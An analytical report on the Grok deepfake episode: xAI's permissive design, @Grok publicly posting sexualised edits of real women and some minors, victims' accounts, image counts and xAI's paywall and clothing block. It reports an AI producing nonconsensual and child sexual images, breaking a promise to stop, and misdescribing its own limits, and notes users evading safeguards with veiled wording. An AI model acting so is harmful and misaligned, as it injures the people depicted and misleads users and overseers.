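Both instructions are reckless when applied to sexual pictures, because if Grok misjudges someone's age, it makes child sexual abuse material. They would be sensible in other settings, since most people who ask a chatbot about poisons mean no harm, and a nineteen-year-old is a teenager. But neither, as Virginia quotes them, is an instruction to undress a real person, and "assume good intent" can't explain the Reuters tests, in which Grok edited photographs after reporters had said their intentions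 were bad. The system prompt shows that xAI wanted Grok to lean towards granting requests, but not which requests xAI wanted people to make.

There is stronger evidence that xAI could have blocked many of these pictures and did not. Salvaggio points out that Grok was already marking some images as unsuitable for work, so that users had to click to see them. The software had therefore classified those pictures as sexual, and xAI could have used that classification to withhold them. Such a filter cannot detect whether the woman in a picture has agreed to it, but @Grok was often working from a photograph posted by someone other than the user making the request, which should have been a sign that she might not have agreed.

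One anonymous person who worked on Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to "undress" someone were common from spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. No published count supports the estimate, but if it is even roughly right, people at xAI could see the written rules failing months before the craze. The company then brought editing to everyone on X. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), Ben Winters contrasted the standalone app of August, which had "included friction for using real photos", with an account that would now undress people on command.

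Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told PBS that users find creative ways around safeguards even when a platform is acting in good faith. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said in the same broadcast that Grok had confirmed that she did not consent, promised to stop making pictures of her, and then made more explicit ones. Presumably nobody at xAI designed Grok to make that promise and break it, so her case looks more like a malfunction than intended behavior.

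But xAI had also made its own task harder. Pfefferkorn told Business Insider that a company that doesn't "draw a hard line at anything unpleasant" has more grey areas to police. Jones argued in Virginia's complaint that most major developers avoid nonconsensual images by designing their products not to make sexualised images. xAI gave up that simple protection when it decided to allow adult content. Grok then had to tell invented people from real ones, and xAI released it to all of X before Grok could do so reliably.

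### Musk's reactions in early January

On 31 December, Musk posted the picture of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) date the surge of interest in Grok's image editing to that day. @Grok produced 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days beginning with them, about fourteen times as many. Those totals include harmless pictures. We also can't tell from them how much of the rise Musk caused, because xAI had introduced the editing feature only about a week earlier and crazes tend to grow on their own.

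Musk kept joking as the pictures spread. On 2 January he replied with laugh-cry emojis to AI edits of famous people, including himself, in bikinis, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*. When a user said their feed looked like a bar full of bikini-clad women, he replied with another laugh-cry emoji. Around the same time, he shared a picture of a toaster in a striped bikini and wrote that he "couldn't stop laughing about this one", The Free Press Journal reported. On 3 January he promised consequences for users who made illegal content. Three days later, Fortune found that Grok would still respond to "put her in a transparent bikini".

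Winters complained that Musk had "sought to make these features a joke". He had, but it matters who or what the pictures showed. Musk had obviously agreed to the picture of himself, and the picture of a toaster could not humiliate anyone. The pictures of other famous people are harder to defend, since it seems unlikely that they had all agreed to appear in bikinis.

The most plausible reading is that Musk found bikini edits funny, did not much care whether the people in them had consented, and objected only to illegal content. Whether that amounts to encouraging nonconsensual intimate images depends on what counts as intimate. The attorneys general included bikini images, so by their definition the head of xAI was publicly enjoying the images they objected to while Grok made more of them. Other users could reasonably take this as permission. If "intimate" covers only nudity and sex acts,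 his posts look callous but do not invite anyone to make intimate images.

Musk also had a commercial reason to be pleased. Siddiqui and colleagues report that average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period in December, and Musk boasted about the app's place in the app store rankings. D.C. Attorney General Brian Schwalb said in his office's press release that X had "encouraged and profited from" the mass production of deepfake pornography. The rise in downloads suggests that the company gained from the episode, but it doesn't show that the company planned it.

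### xAI's reply and the competing readings

Musk's account of Grok was the opposite of the attorneys general's slogan. He said that Grok refused illegal requests, and that if "adversarial hacking" of its prompts occasionally produced something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". In the United States, with the adult setting on, Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as R-rated films do. X declared that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) adds that the 14 January restriction on @Grok also applied to paying subscribers.

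This position is coherent, and it rests on the distinction that the attorneys general skip. xAI has kept to it since. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* notes that the company's later terms still allowed for "sexual situations" while its documentation banned abusive use. The position also fits Spicy mode as it stood in August 2025, but it fits early January badly, because asking Grok to put a woman in a bikini is not adversarial hacking and xAI did not fix the problem immediately. A week passed between Musk's laugh-cry emojis and the first restriction on @Grok.

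Readers of the letter disagree about how serious its accusation is. Lawyers at Kelley Drye write that the attorneys general "do not accuse xAI of purposefully designing the platform for malicious purposes", and expect only reasonable oversight "once harmful use is identified". The letter's wording partly supports this reading, since the attorneys general hedged with "seemed" and "appeared" and used "purposefully" about explicit conversation, which is legal.

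But Kelley Drye reaches this mild reading partly by applying "feature, not a bug" to Grok's explicit chat behaviour, when the attorneys general used those words about the ability to create nonconsensual intimate images. With that phrase and "encouraging this behavior by design", the attorneys general came close to saying that xAI wanted the images made.

Some of xAI's critics went further. Winters blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices by individuals at the company", and Salvaggio argued under the heading "The purpose of an AI system is what it does". That principle would close the gap in the attorneys general's argument, because Grok did undress people. But it would also make every fault that a company leaves unfixed one of the company's purposes.

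When Jones sued in November, he reworded the slogan: "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." The evidence supports this version much better. xAI sold Grok as less restrained than its rivals and instructed it to give users the benefit of the doubt. Jones's claim can be true even if nobody at xAI wanted women undressed. It requires only that the company preferred a chatbot that rarely refused and was slow to change that when users targeted real people.

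## Why public posting on X mattered

Most image generators show a picture only to the person who asked for it, but on X the @Grok account published its pictures, so Grok's weak safeguards did more damage. In their main accusation, the attorneys general blamed Grok for the "public dissemination" of intimate images as well as their production. Their point about xAI's link to a large social network also depends on this public posting.

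### How a request became a public reply

When a stranger asked @Grok to alter a woman's holiday photograph, Grok posted the fake as a reply beneath the original. She would probably get a notification, and anyone who opened her photograph could scroll down to the fake and the request that produced it. The stranger didn't have to save the image, find somewhere to post it or decide whether to share it.

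Someone who makes such a picture with a private generator has to take a separate step to share it, and many presumably never do. Making the picture still wrongs the woman, but if it isn't shared, she may never learn of it and her colleagues won't come across it. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the Paris-based nonprofit AI Forensics, treats this as a difference in defaults. Grok's output on X was public automatically, whereas people using a standalone chatbot had to choose to share what they made.

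People had put fakes on social networks before. Sameer P of the RATI Foundation, an Indian group that works on online abuse, told The Quint that people used to look for content elsewhere and then bring it onto the platform. Now, he said, they could generate it there "in a split second".

People were publicly requesting sexual fakes on 4chan long before they did so on X. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that 86.1% of sampled posts on 4chan's Adult Requests board were such requests. But on 4chan someone has to be willing to make the image, and the woman in the photograph is unlikely to be reading the board. On X, @Grok made the image itself and posted it where she would see it.

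Most mentions of @Grok appeared under someone else's post. Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the account between 25 December and 1 January for *Grok Unleashed*, an earlier AI Forensics report. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of the replies came from someone other than the original poster, so about 93% of the mentions were under another person's post.

The 50,000 posts include every kind of mention of Grok, including questions to the chatbot, and Bouchaud estimated that at least a quarter were requests for images. The share of image requests that concerned someone else's photograph could therefore be higher or lower than 93%. The later policy brief obscures this distinction by describing all 50,000 posts as requests for images.

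Some victims had not posted anything on X. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) cites reports that users were uploading photographs from outside X for Grok to alter. Although the altered picture was just as public, a woman without an account would get no notification and might not hear about it for weeks.

### What the victims described

Julie Yukari, a 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro, told Reuters that she posted a photo of herself in a red dress shortly before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day, among hundreds of likes, she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. She assumed Grok would refuse, but pictures of her nearly naked were soon circulating on X.

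If someone had made the same pictures in a private app and kept them, Yukari would probably never have known. Because of the notifications, she found out within a day and could see strangers asking for the pictures. The location made it worse because the people most likely to open the thread had come to look at her photograph, and her attached account identified her. She described "feeling shame for a body that is not even mine".

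When Yukari protested on X, copycats asked Grok for even more explicit pictures of her. Anyone who saw her complaint could join in the harassment by typing a reply. *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by The Star, describes a similar experience for an influencer known as BBJess. Websites had finally begun to remove older fakes of her when people used Grok to make a flood of new ones, and the posts got worse after she defended herself.

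An Indian woman whom Deepfake Watch calls Nisha became a target only because she had criticised the trend. A man took her display picture, the only photograph she had uploaded, and had Grok edit it in a reply thread to show her in a bikini. X told her the image did not break its rules.

Maddie, a 23-year-old pre-medical student, had similar trouble getting X to act. She had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had it replace the bikini with dental floss. According to The Star, she and her friends reported the images and heard nothing. When she reported a different post by one of the two strangers, X found no violation.

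Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, tried to prevent Grok from editing her images. She told Grok in a post that she did not consent, and she blocked its account. Neither worked, and she could not leave X because she needed it for her job. One user who knew she had survived cancer asked Grok to make her bald. Before the attorneys general demanded a control over @Grok, she had looked for one and failed to find it.

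These women chose to speak to journalists, so their cases may be worse than most. But the women describe the same order of events, and in three cases criticism or protest came before new images.

Public results also encourage imitation. A person who sees one of these threads learns what to type, that it works, and that nobody stopped the last person who tried it. PetaPixel says the craze started with famous people, including Musk, before it "snowballed" to everyone else. Bouchaud's separate collection of 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, an average of between two and three each, so a small group of heavy users did not produce them all.

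The wording of the requests offers some evidence of copying. *Grok'd*, a report by CIR, a British nonprofit that investigates online abuse, examined an hour of requests on 7 January and found similar or repeated language in more than half of them. Dozens were nearly identical. But CIR had collected the requests by searching for keywords, which would make them look more alike than they were, and "Put her in a bikini" is so short that two people could easily write it independently. The copycats who pursued Yukari are better evidence, because they were plainly reacting to what they had seen.

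CIR found a different kind of imitation in the requests about men, who were the subjects of 28% of the sample. Users asked for pictures of men as fat, infantilised or dressed as clowns. The repetition looked to CIR like pile-ons intended to humiliate someone in front of an audience, and a picture does little to achieve that if nobody else sees it.

### How many images there were

Because @Grok posted its images publicly on X, outsiders could count them. Conger and colleagues reported in The New York Times that it posted 4.4 million images in nine days, a total they took from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. By what they called a conservative estimate, at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million,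 contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 images from 11 days. Using AI to help classify them, it judged 12,995 to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images in total would be sexualised. Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, analysed what @Grok posted over one day and reported an hourly rate.

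| Count | Period | What it included | Sexualised images | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January (216 hours) | Women | 1.8 million | 8,350 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January (264 hours) | Women, men and children | 3 million | 11,360 |
| Genevieve Oh | 5 to 6 January (24 hours) | Images she identified as suggestive or "nudifying" | 161,000 | 6,700 |

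The highest rate is about 70% above the lowest. Differences in the dates account for some of this, but they can't explain why the Center's rate is higher than the Times's. The Center's period began two days before Musk's posts set off the surge, which should have lowered its average. Its rate is higher because it included men and children and treated swimwear or underwear as enough to make a picture sexualised.

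Oh's figure is harder to reconcile with the other two. She calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, a larger share than anyone else found, yet her hourly count of sexualised images is the lowest. If that percentage applies to the day she studied, @Grok was posting about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, compared with an average of about 20,400 in the Times's data. Either the day was unusually quiet or she captured only part of the output, and Bloomberg's report doesn't explain how she collected her data.

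Bouchaud's sample is useful for checking the proportions, but not the total. He had one of Google's Gemini models examine the 20,000 images, posted between Christmas Day and New Year's Day, and confirmed the results by reviewing 100 himself. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people looked like women. Roughly 43% of all the images therefore showed women in minimal clothing, close to the Times's 41%. The match is partly luck, since the dates and definitions differ, but it makes a large error in either figure less likely.

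Reuters counted requests rather than pictures, and found 102 attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis during ten minutes at midday Eastern time on 2 January. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. At that pace it would have made about 170 such pictures an hour, a tiny fraction of the other estimates.

Reuters said it could not determine the total number of requests. Its count covered one kind of request, and most of those it tallied disappeared within 90 minutes. The count is more useful as a sign that Grok did not grant every request, even near the height of the craze, than as a measure of the total.

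The estimates for children are less certain because they rest on far fewer pictures. The Center found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and scaled that up to an estimate of about 23,300. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages could widen that range. On 15 January, 29% of the 101 images were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

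Bouchaud reported that 2% of his images, sexualised or not, showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger. He checked those by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the whole sample. The Center's share was about 0.5%. In most of Bouchaud's examples, teenagers had asked Grok for something innocent, such as a picture of themselves as a ballerina, and other users then asked in the comments for sexual or degrading versions. Some examples showed much younger children.

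None of these researchers could determine how many of the pictures were nonconsensual. Engadget notes that the Center did not examine the prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and images of invented people. Some users were also editing pictures of themselves. The number of nonconsensual images must therefore be lower than the number of sexualised ones, but the victims' accounts and the wording of the requests suggest that it was still very large.

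The attorneys general used different estimates. The North Carolina Department of Justice quoted the Times's figures, while the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) used Oh's 6,700 an hour. The D.C. Attorney General wrote of "tens of thousands" of images, a total @Grok would have passed within a day at any of the three rates. These differences do not affect their argument, which holds even with the lowest of these numbers.

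### The comparison with deepfake websites

Oh's count also covered new images on other sites, which led to the claim that Grok was producing 84 times as many as the five leading deepfake websites combined. Bloomberg wrote, in the text The Star printed, that the other top five sites "averaged 79 new AI undressing images per hour". TechSpot and heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* both took 79 to be the combined figure, and heise online rounded the result up to "almost 100 times".

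The sentence could equally mean that each site averaged 79 an hour. The five together would then have produced 395 an hour, and the figure of 84 would compare Grok with the average site. The safer claim is therefore that Grok made at least 17 times as many as the five sites combined.

Conger and her co-authors made a similar comparison with Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. By the Times's estimate, @Grok was posting 43,000 sexualised pictures of women about every five hours. But most people would consider a pornographic video worse than a bikini picture, so these numbers don't measure harm.

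Both comparisons also leave out pictures people made in private. Oh could presumably count only what a website displayed, so her figures would not include apps that sent pictures straight to the customer's phone. That would exclude most of the nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores, which have hundreds of millions of downloads. @Grok clearly published far more of these pictures than any known rival, but it is uncertain whether it made more, because its public output can't be fairly compared with that of tools used in private.

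### Whether xAI was unique

The claim that xAI was "unique among the major AI labs" is false if it means only that xAI's major AI model was connected to a major social network under the same owner. Meta has built its own AI assistant into Facebook and Instagram, which are much larger than X. Alphabet, which owns both Google's AI models and YouTube, is a weaker example.

AI Forensics' policy brief lists the shared ownership of X and xAI among its reasons for holding the company responsible. A lab that only licensed its model to another company's network could say it had no control over how the network used the model. xAI could not say that, but neither could Meta, which also owns both an image generator and the networks where people post its images.

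The claim is much easier to defend if it is about @Grok's public edits of other people's photographs. None of the researchers who measured the January images describes Meta's assistant making such edits. Experts on online harassment told Conger and her co-authors that the spread of sexualised images on X was unique for its "public nature and sheer scale", which describes an event and a feature rather than a company's structure.

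ChatGPT and Nano Banana, Google's image generator, normally show a picture only to the person who asked for it, so their misuse would be less visible than Grok's even if it were just as common. CIR observed that people had "far less visibly abused" these two tools and took this as a sign that even basic safeguards work. The safeguards may well work, but the private display of images could also explain the difference.

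Grok's link to X counts against xAI mainly in combination with Grok's weak safeguards. Connecting a model to a social network multiplies its output, whether or not that output is harmful. Meta's model refused the requests that Reuters sent it, so if Meta had given that model an account that behaved like @Grok, most of its replies to such requests would have been public refusals. The attorneys general would have had a stronger argument if they had tied the link to the weak safeguards instead of calling the link unique.

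### More explicit images on the app and website

Public posting was only part of the problem, because the worst material was not on X. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* describes videos that people made with Grok Imagine on Grok's separate website and app. Many showed full nudity or sex, and some were violent. Some showed invented people, but others used the likenesses of female celebrities and television presenters.

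Grok did not publish these automatically. To show one to somebody, a user had to share its link, and anyone with the link might then be able to open it. WIRED looked at links that Google had indexed or that users had shared on a deepfake pornography forum, along with a cache of about 1,200 others. Around 800 links in the cache still led to images or video, according to Bouchaud, who reviewed them. Almost a tenth of the 800 appeared to show very young people in sexual activity.

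AI Forensics later analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority of the material depicted nudity or sex. Neither collection shows what people typically did with the app. Somebody had shared or archived the links WIRED reviewed, and people may be more likely to share their most extreme results. But even a biased sample shows that Grok could make such material, and that it did so where public posting played no part.

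The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps remove child sexual abuse material, reported a case in which people made images with one service and took them to another, as abusers did before @Grok existed. Its analysts found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to have come from Grok Imagine, according to The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). Users of a dark web forum were boasting about having made them.

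This evidence weakens the attorneys general's point about X, because Grok made explicit material as a result of how permissive xAI had allowed its models to be, which had nothing to do with X. The connection to X does explain who the victims were and how they were hurt. Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6% of the @Grok images that Bouchaud collected, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. They were easy to reach because their photographs were already on X, and the people who knew them were on X too.

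By 13–14 January, the share of @Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics. Grok's app and website were still producing sexual images of people a week later. European rules for large platforms covered what @Grok posted on X but not what people made in the app, so European regulators also had more power over the public posts.

The attorneys general also asked xAI to show that its safeguards worked in the app and on the website. Their proposed control over @Grok would have spared someone like Yukari the replies under her own photograph, but it would not have stopped a stranger from saving the photograph and altering it in the app.

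## How easy Grok made it, and what happened when xAI added barriers

The attorneys general complained that Grok had made nonconsensual intimate images "as easy as the click of a button". In a passage that CNHI prints, they wrote that people had "sought out" nudify tools. They did not define ease, but a useful definition covers the number of steps, the skill they take, the price, any checks on who the user is, and the risk that the tool will refuse. A company can change one of these without changing the others. xAI did roughly that in January 2026, when it first raised the price and then, a few days later, made refusals more likely. Its restrictions are therefore a partial test of how much ease contributed to the craze.

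### What a user had to do

The phrase about a button was shorthand for a process with a few steps. To have @Grok alter a stranger's photograph, a user with an X account replied to a post containing the photograph, mentioned @Grok and described the change. X also had an "Edit image" button that opened a similar tool and didn't require a public reply, but the user still had to type what they wanted. xAI had introduced image generation and editing on X for free, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

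To use a nudify app, a person had to find one, install it or open its website, save the woman's photograph from wherever she had posted it, and upload the photograph. Many charged money. Anyone who wanted to share the result then had to save it and post it somewhere.

| | Nudify app | @Grok account | "Edit image" on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the tool | Search a store or the web | Already on X | Already on X |
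| Supplying the photograph | Save and upload it | Reply to the post | Select it on X |
| Giving the instruction | Often a menu | A typed sentence | A click and a typed sentence |
| Price in early January | Free or paid | Free | Free |
| Risk of refusal | Low | Moderate | Unclear |
| Showing others | A separate step | Automatic | A separate step |

Grok users had less work to do before and after making an image, because the tool, the photograph and the audience were all on X. Making the image itself was not easier with Grok than with ClothOff. The lawsuit against ClothOff describes paying customers choosing poses from a menu, which is closer to the click of a button than typing a request is, and an app built to undress people is unlikely to refuse.

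Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that nudify tools had never had "the distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform" that Musk gave Grok. He did not say how he measured ease of use. Most of Grok's ease of use came from its integration with X, so he may have been counting one advantage twice.

Grok also took almost no skill to use. AI Forensics stresses that simple requests worked, without users having to get around any safeguard. By contrast, running an open model at home takes a suitable computer and some patience with software.

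Identity checks were even lighter on Grok's separate website. In January, CIR found that visitors could make nudified images there without logging in or giving a bank card, and that the age check, where there was one, was a box to tick. When a CIR staff member uploaded a childhood photograph of themselves, the site altered that too.

### Why small barriers can matter

A few minutes of extra effort would probably deter many people who join a craze, though not the determined ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred users see a thread in which @Grok has put a woman in a bikini, and thirty of them would type a sentence to see another such picture. If each of those thirty had to find an app, upload a photograph and pay, perhaps three would bother. The others would lose interest, or have time to think about what they were doing.

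At least some of the misuse on X looked impulsive. Users targeted Julie Yukari because she had just protested, and the woman called Nisha because she had just criticised the trend. An irritated user could act on the impulse within a minute. Bouchaud's sample also averaged fewer than three images per user.

Barriers may do less to deter determined users. CIR found that prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse in the hour it studied, and their users would probably put up with some inconvenience. Hundreds of millions of downloads of nudify apps also suggest that a great many people will look for a tool when they have to. Still, CIR thought that even an imperfect billing check sets the threshold "far higher" for casual users. That is a reasonable judgement, but CIR did not measure the effect.

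### Whether refusal is the real difference

A defender of xAI could reply that every capable chatbot is easy to use, so Grok stood out because it complied with such requests, not because it was easy. With ChatGPT or Gemini, a user opens the app, uploads a photograph and types a sentence, which is perhaps two steps more than @Grok required and no harder. ChatGPT would have been nearly as convenient if OpenAI had let it comply.

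WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* notes that OpenAI's and Google's systems do not directly permit users to make nudes, although people have found ways past their safety measures. Refusals still make the images harder to produce, because the user has to find wording that works, which takes more time and skill than typing a single sentence.

Refusals also matter less when a request takes fewer steps. In the ten minutes that Reuters watched on 2 January, Grok complied fully with only about a fifth of the requests for bikini pictures. That success rate would put people off if each attempt required a new upload and a fee, but on X they could try again in a few seconds for free.

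Still, the attorneys general made two separate complaints, that xAI had built a permissive model and that Grok made images easy to create. The second would add nothing to the first if the only difference were which requests Grok refused. xAI's first restriction helps to separate the two because it changed the price of making an image without, as far as outsiders could tell, changing which images Grok would make.

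### The limit on free users, 9 January

On 9 January @Grok began falsely telling people who asked for a picture that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". *No, Grok hasn’t paywalled its deepfake image feature* (Hart, 2026) reported that X had only partly restricted access. Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* confirmed that people could still edit pictures for free on X's website and in its app. Tech Brew (2026) called the restriction "half-hearted (at best)". Bloomberg added that Grok's standalone app also remained free.

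The limit therefore applied almost only to public replies. xAI had stopped free users from getting edited pictures by addressing @Grok in public, the method that did most to humiliate people, but they could still get the same pictures without addressing it. Ars Technica points out that those edits did not appear in the public feed.

The number of public images fell after xAI limited @Grok's image generation to paying users. Conger and colleagues date the limit to 8 January and write that it reduced the number significantly, but they give no figure for the days afterwards. AI Forensics found that paying users accounted for 22% of @Grok's images before the limit and virtually all of them after it. If subscribers had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had signed up, the total would have fallen by 78%.

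This is the best evidence that ease of use mattered separately from whether Grok refused requests. A subscription cost $8 a month, and anyone who cared enough about making these pictures could have bought one. If most free users had done so, the volume would soon have recovered. But the evidence covers only what @Grok posted, so it misses users who switched to "Edit image" or the standalone app and might still have got the picture there.

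The limit did little to stop determined abusers. On the day it took effect, CIR's analysts needed 15 minutes to find two ways users were still making child sexual abuse material with Grok, and they reported both to X.

### The dispute over the paywall

Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that the British government had called the limit "insulting" to victims. The prime minister's spokesperson said X had turned a feature capable of making unlawful images "into a premium service". Virginia repeated the charge in its November lawsuit, arguing that the change did not stop people from making the images and "simply made that generation profitable" (quoted by OPB).

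The moral objection is sound. If a picture wrongs the woman in it, it wrongs her just as much when the user has paid $8, and selling access gives the company a financial interest in that wrong. But "simply" overstates what happened, because restricting @Grok to subscribers also reduced the number of public images. It is unclear how much xAI earned from the restriction, since many of the people who could still use @Grok were already subscribers.

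AI Forensics' figures suggest that more than three-quarters of @Grok's images came from people affected by the limit. Ashley St. Clair told Nolan that the limit was "not effective at all", which was probably true in her own case. She said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, which on X generally means paying.

Supporters of a paywall, including CIR up to a point, argue that users who have given billing details are easier to identify and find it harder to return once banned. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, was unconvinced. He told Nolan that users could easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. He also said that the paywall was meant to find offenders after Grok had made the picture, and that it put no new limits on the model itself.

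Traceability also helps only if the company passes on what it knows. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports on tips about AI-generated abuse material that xAI sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. According to the centre, more than 90% of the tips were useless because xAI almost always left out key information. Dupré does not specify what was missing, so it may not have been the user's identity. Even so, such incomplete tips weaken the case for a policy that depends on catching people afterwards.

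### The block on revealing edits, 14 January

The block on editing real people into revealing clothing came five days after the paywall and applied to subscribers too. X also said, DW reported, that it would block users from generating such pictures where they were illegal. These restrictions made refusals more likely without changing the price.

On X, the block mostly worked against the requests that had driven the craze. Conger and colleagues found that in the following week @Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis. It still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, so xAI seems to have based its rule on particular garments, although the complaint was about the women's lack of consent.

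AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's images showing minimal clothing fell from about half before the restrictions to below 10% by 13–14 January. The paywall alone can hardly explain this fall. It would have reduced the total number of images, but the share would have stayed about the same unless paying users were much less interested in such pictures than everyone else.

The share had already fallen by about the time X announced the block, so xAI may have introduced the block before the announcement or made other changes that it never announced. Horvath, reporting for NBC News, also found that the reply account was open only to paying customers and had apparently stopped making sexualised deepfakes.

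Together, xAI's measures may have cut the number of @Grok images showing minimal clothing by more than 95%. This rough estimate assumes that subscribers kept requesting images at their old rate, which would have reduced @Grok's output to 22% of its earlier level, and that the share of images showing minimal clothing fell from about half to under a tenth. No outside count of the total after 14 January is available to check the estimate, but the D.C. Attorney General said the attorneys general accepted that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the volume.

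Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) concluded that xAI's changes stopped some of the more obvious requests, but that people could get around them with creative phrasing. In the Reuters tests at the end of January, Grok still produced sexualised images for two-thirds of the prompts. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) contrasts results like these with xAI's earlier description of sexualised pictures of minors as an "isolated" lapse.

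### The app and the website

The 14 January block left Grok's own app and website largely unchanged. WIRED used free accounts on the website in Britain and the United States to remove clothing from people in photographs. "We can generate nudity in ways that Grok on X cannot," Bouchaud told the magazine. Horvath found the same difference between Grok on X and the standalone services, but also found that Grok's tab inside X, where users talk to the chatbot privately, still undressed people.

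On the day of the announcement, Musk asked on X whether anyone could "actually break Grok image moderation". WIRED reported that several users replied with pictures, apparently from Grok, that contained nudity or undressing. The app and website did have moderation. Some users complained that they could no longer make content they had made before, and Grok blocked some of Bouchaud's attempts.

A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards worked, and a chatbot's description of its own restrictions is no substitute for testing them. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that when Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January, it declined and replied that users could not "reliably generate naked or half-naked images" with it. Only the day before, AI Forensics had analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of them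 sexual.

By 19 March xAI had limited Grok Imagine to paying subscribers on both the app and the website. This ended the free access that testers had been using since January. The effect on the number of images made is unknown, because outsiders could not count what people made in private.

The paywall did not end the problem. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) analysed creations that users had made public. It found nudity and sex acts, and pictures and videos of celebrities and at least one politician being held captive by a giant man. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, reports dozens of items, some of which looked photographic while others were stylised. Some of their creators had replaced direct requests with veiled descriptions.

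The dozens of items WIRED found can't be compared with January's millions, because WIRED was looking at examples people had left in public view and did not estimate how much Grok Imagine had produced in total. WIRED did establish that Grok would still make such material and that xAI was still hosting it. Some of the material became unavailable after WIRED got in touch. IBTimes UK credits xAI with removing the links the magazine had found, so the company could evidently take the pictures down once someone else had pointed them out.

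Canada's privacy commissioner published preliminary findings the same month. According to InternetUA, the commissioner found that xAI might have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in proper safeguards from the start, and had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked. This is more cautious than finding that the restrictions had failed. xAI is much better placed than outsiders to provide that evidence because it receives every request and stores the results.

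After Oregon and Virginia sued in November, X said in a statement quoted by Dupré that people who tried to make sexual images of minors with Grok Imagine had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". When some succeeded earlier in the year, it added, "we acted promptly to tighten its protections". In the bikini craze, @Grok acted on simple requests, though X's description may be accurate about some of the users it referred to. "Promptly" also overstates X's speed, since free accounts on the website could still remove clothing after the January announcement, and the paywall there came about two months later. Virginia also alleges that users openly traded ways around Grok's limits and that the companies were slow to respond.

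### How much of the fall design explains

Almost everything that might have reduced the number of images on X happened within about a week. The European Commission ordered X to preserve documents about Grok on 8 January. Britain's prime minister said he was open to banning X, two countries blocked Grok, and newspapers were calling the pictures abuse. Some users probably stopped out of shame or fear of the police. Others would have got bored anyway. X's head of product had boasted on 6 January of the highest engagement in the site's history, and engagement doesn't usually stay at a record level.

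In mid-January, @Grok ignored requests that it would have fulfilled on New Year's Day. Fear and boredom can reduce how many people ask, but they can't make @Grok ignore the people who still do. The ignored requests that Conger and her colleagues reported are therefore good evidence that the block itself prevented pictures.

The app and website serve as a control group, though an imperfect one. They had the same owner and bad publicity as @Grok but not the same restrictions, and testers could still use them to undress people. If publicity had been enough to stop Grok from making these images, it should have stopped them there too. But people used the app privately, and nobody outside the company knows whether they used it more or less after 14 January. Some may have moved there from X, in which case the fall in public posts overstates the fall in images.

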